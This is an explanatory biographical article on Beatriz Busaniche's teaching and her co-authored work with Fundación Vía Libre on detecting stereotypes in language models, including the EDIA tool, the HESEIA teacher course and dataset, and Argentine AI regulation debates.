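Busaniche has long taught at universities alongside her work at Vía Libre, and since 2022 she has co-authored research on artificial intelligence (AI). By July 2013 she held two posts in the communication degree at the Universidad de Buenos Aires (UBA), according to the author notes in *Arte y cultura en circulación* (2013), by Busaniche, Fossatti and colleagues. She was an assistant in the data workshop of Martín Becerra, a media policy specialist, and headed a seminar called "Copyright / Copyleft". She was still finishing her master's degree at FLACSO.

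The seminar's subtitle referred to debates on copyright and access to culture. Evelin Heidel, a colleague from Creative Commons, was Busaniche's assistant. The notes do not outline either course. The book gives a better idea of how Vía Libre and its partners taught copyright to beginners, because most of it comes from a free online course they ran in September and October 2012. About 650 people registered. The lessons covered how copyright law grew, how to choose a free licence and how artists can earn money while using one. The editors added an older essay by Busaniche on why she avoids the phrase "intellectual property".

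Some time after October 2020, Busaniche taught on a distance-learning diploma in freedom of expression at the law faculty of the Universidad de Buenos Aires (UBA). UBA also lists Becerra and David Kaye, who had just finished six years as the United Nations expert on free expression, as teachers on the diploma. By then Busaniche was teaching undergraduates and postgraduates at UBA and FLACSO. Her Heinrich Böll Foundation profile also lists undergraduate courses at Torcuato Di Tella, a private university in Buenos Aires, and postgraduate courses at UNTREF, a public university in the city's suburbs, but does not name the courses.

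That profile is undated, but its photograph's file name refers to a United Nations copyright meeting held in March 2023, so the current page probably dates from then or later. None of these sources is from 2025 or 2026, so they cannot establish which posts she still holds. A research paper from November 2025 lists Vía Libre as her only affiliation. This confirms her place at the foundation but doesn't settle whether she still teaches, since researchers often list only the institution behind the work.

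Busaniche was teaching about AI by 2023, when she helped give a talk on AI, ethics and human rights for UTEC, a technological university in Uruguay. UTEC (2023) lists the topics as the causes and effects of bias, the transparency of algorithms, and the rules on discrimination and civil liability. Guido Ivetta, a computer scientist who works with Vía Libre, gave the next session, on how language models work.

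### Testing language models without programming

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from huge amounts of text, and it picks up the prejudices in that text. Researchers call a system biased when its errors affect some groups more than others for reasons other than chance. Vía Libre's AI project began from a complaint about who gets to look for such bias. In *A methodology to characterize bias and harmful stereotypes in natural language processing*, Alonso Alemany, Benotti and colleagues (2022) observe that most of the available tools require programming or machine learning knowledge, which people who study or suffer discrimination seldom have. Busaniche is the last of the paper's 13 authors.

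Their first example concerns word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

A higher value means the words share more contexts. To look for gender bias, a tester writes one list of feminine words ("woman", "mother", "daughter") and one of masculine words, then checks which list a word such as "nurse" is closer to. Alonso Alemany and colleagues did this with 16 words, and in English eight were closer to the feminine list. In Spanish translation only five were, partly because Spanish nouns have grammatical gender and the translation used for "nurse", *enfermero*, is masculine. A test designed for English can therefore mislead in Spanish. The result also depends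 on the words in the lists, and somebody who knows the language and the local forms of discrimination is likely to choose better words.

The Argentine paper goes further and argues that "algorithmic calculations or adjustments" cannot reduce social risk. Computer scientists such as Tolga Bolukbasi, by contrast, had proposed in 2016 to find the part of an embedding that encodes gender and remove it mathematically from words that should be neutral. The paper's case for involving other experts is convincing, but it doesn't show that the mathematics is useless, and a team could do both.

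The team's own tool is EDIA, a Spanish acronym for "stereotypes and discrimination in artificial intelligence". Users type words or sentences into a graphical interface and don't need to write code. Alonso Alemany, Benotti and colleagues (2023) presented it at a workshop on cross-cultural language technology, again with Busaniche as a co-author. Funding for the first paper, the prototype and a pilot came through the A+ Alliance, which runs a feminist AI research network with Canadian public money. Mozilla's Data Futures Lab added an award in 2024.

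The A+ Alliance's *E.D.I.A* lists Busaniche in a team of three with Laura Alonso Alemany and Luciana Benotti. According to a second A+ Alliance notice, Alonso Alemany and Benotti, both computer scientists, led the project, and Busaniche led the foundation that developed it. She was therefore a co-author, but nothing suggests that she directed the technical research.

### One pair of sentences

The tests for language models use minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ only in one detail about a social group. A group of Argentine teachers wrote this one:

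- A teacher from Buenos Aires is rich.
- A teacher from Buenos Aires is poor.

A language model can give each word a probability based on the words around it. EDIA ranks the two sentences by log-likelihood, roughly the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. Suppose the "poor" sentence scores −21 and the "rich" one −23. The scores differ by 2, and *e*² is about 7.4, so the "poor" sentence is roughly seven times as likely according to the model.

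One such result would prove little. "Poor" may be the more common word in sentences of this kind, or the model may have learned from news reports, since teachers' low pay is a real dispute in Argentina. A tester would want to change the profession, then the city, and see whether the preference remains.

The test can also be done on paper, with people instead of a model. Teachers sat in groups of about eight. Each wrote at least two sentences on a worksheet, folded it to hide the answers and passed it to a neighbour, who did the same. When the sheets came back, the teachers could see that colleagues from the same region disagreed about what counted as a common prejudice. The exercise was meant to make them doubt that each sentence in a stereotype test has one correct answer.

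### The HESEIA course

Both exercises come from HESEIA, a course for high-school teachers that Vía Libre ran in 2024 with the National University of Córdoba and the province's education ministry. The name is an acronym for tools to explore bias and stereotypes in AI. The paper *HESEIA* (Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) reports that 245 of the 370 teachers who enrolled finished the course, or 66 per cent, compared with a recent average of 41 per cent for such courses in the region. Busaniche is the seventh of its eight authors.

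The teachers attended six classes, 36 hours in all, and then planned a lesson on AI stereotypes for their own subject. These lessons reached 5,370 students in 189 schools. Students wrote stereotypes such as, in music, that *cuarteto*, Córdoba's popular dance music, is for uneducated people and, in biology, that poor people pollute more. Gender was the most frequent of the named types of bias and made up about a quarter of the labels in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Disability was the least explored.

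The resulting dataset has 45,416 sentences, about a thousand fewer than Ivetta and colleagues had counted in a May 2025 version. Fundación Vía Libre's *HESEIA Sentence Bias Dataset* (2026) explains that participants wrote a phrase with a gap, such as "the * handle money well", and listed words to fill it: Argentines, Australians, the poor, millionaires. The 14,405 phrases produced about three sentences each on average. The foundation left out the work of classes that used paper or another tool, so fewer than the 5,370 students who had the lesson contributed data. The dataset has a copyleft licence, like that of *Argentina Copyleft*.

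Ivetta and colleagues tested four models on the sentences. They first asked whether a sentence expressed a stereotype, and counted the "don't know" answers. When a model answered yes, they asked separately whether it agreed with the stereotype, and counted every answer except a clear no. For comparison, they used several older datasets, including a Spanish version of CrowS-Pairs, a test originally written for the United States.

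| Model | "Don't know", HESEIA | "Don't know", Spanish CrowS-Pairs | Did not reject, HESEIA | Did not reject, Spanish CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53% | 33% | 44% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 22% | 57% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 45% | 23% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 16% | 97% | 93% |

HESEIA produced the highest figure in every column, and the authors conclude that models have learned the stereotypes of other regions better. That is plausible, but region cannot be the whole explanation, because StereoSet, an English-language dataset about the United States, came within two points of HESEIA in some tests. In every dataset, Mistral 7B failed to reject at least three quarters of the stereotypes it recognised, which looks more like a general failure at the task than a specific weakness on Argentina.

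The sentences may also be to blame. The organisers kept offensive material out of the classrooms, and what remains can be mild or obscure. Many people would hesitate to call one example, "Wind power is accessible to the rich", a stereotype. Filling the gaps also creates sentences that may match no known prejudice. The paper acknowledges that nobody outside the participating communities checked the sentences, so it is hard to tell a model's ignorance from a reasonable "don't know". The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models in use at the end of 2026.

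The course seems to have changed the teachers' opinions. Before it, most of them gave middling answers to statements such as "AI systems have no opinions and cannot discriminate". Afterwards, more than 60 per cent disagreed with each of the five statements. But there was no comparison group, and the teachers answered the second time as they handed in their final project, when they knew what the instructors thought. No one followed them up after the course. They had also volunteered, so many were probably already interested in the subject.

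### Beyond Córdoba

The full title of the HESEIA paper refers to Latin America, but nearly all the teachers came from Córdoba and nearby. In a follow-up covering 15 countries, *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025) worked with Google researchers to collect 4,789 associations between a nationality and a trait. Busaniche is not an author. Participants rated the associations that others had added, which reduced repetition. The follow-up covered more countries, but its participants were a much narrower social group than the teachers of Córdoba and their students. Only 83 people took part, at an AI workshop and an online programming event, and 92 per cent of them could read and write English.

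LACES is also relevant to the earlier claim about calculation, because automatic methods of removing bias worked less well on its stereotypes than on the standard ones. This supports the Argentine researchers' complaint that such methods neglect their region, although better regional data might also improve the methods.

Other groups have built Latin American tests without working in classrooms. *SESGO* (2025) uses 4,156 Spanish-language prompts, many written around popular sayings that most people recognise, to study prejudice about gender, race, class and migration. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) draws questions about popular culture from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and finds that models answer more accurately about Spain than about Latin America. This dataset measures knowledge rather than prejudice, but the result is independent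 evidence of the regional gap that HESEIA was meant to expose.

### Busaniche's views on AI

Busaniche has argued at length under her own name about copyright and electronic voting. The sources include no interview, article or testimony in which she ranks the harms of AI, sets out the AI law she wants or answers warnings of catastrophe, though she may well have done so elsewhere. They do include work on AI that she signed with others and advice from the foundation she leads.

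The 2022 paper deals with harm that existing systems can do. Alonso Alemany and colleagues mention programs that select job candidates, identify crime suspects and diagnose autism, and they want the people affected to be able to audit these programs. Because the paper's topic is bias, this focus does not show that Busaniche considers other dangers less urgent.

The technology writer Santiago Bilinkis puts more weight on future risks. In an interview with Hadad (2026), *Si creamos una especie o criatura más inteligente que nosotros*, he called it ridiculous to expect that people would set the rules for a creature more intelligent than themselves. He also warned of disinformation, social manipulation and cyberattacks, and urged limits and regulation, so worrying about the future need not mean neglecting the present. Alexander Ditzend, president of the Argentine Society of Artificial Intelligence,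 sees "no evidence" that AI endangers humanity, as Menghini reported in *No hay evidencia* (2026), though he too wants people to adopt it carefully. Neither man was replying to Busaniche, and her position on their disagreement is undocumented.

The nearest thing to a programme on regulation is Fundación Vía Libre's *A Guide to Challenges and Recommendations* (2023). It advises developers to ask first whether a system is needed and has social value, and then to define the problem in non-technical terms with the people who have a stake in it. It also advises them to check the training data for bias and for conflicts with privacy and "intellectual property", a phrase Busaniche avoids. These are recommendations for good practice, which a company could ignore without breaking any law.

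President Javier Milei's government has preferred to leave companies alone. Demian Reidel, then his chief economic adviser, presented low regulation as a reason for American AI firms to invest in Argentina. According to El Cronista's *Milei busca convertir a Argentina en un polo de IA*, he called such investment "insurance" against growing regulatory risk in the United States and Europe. The two approaches conflict most clearly over systems that nobody should build, because the guide's first question allows for a decision not to build, while Reidel's policy leaves that decision to the investor.

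*Marcos regulatorios de la IA* (Guilera, Pomares and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43 AI bills then before Congress. Whether Busaniche supports any of them is also undocumented.
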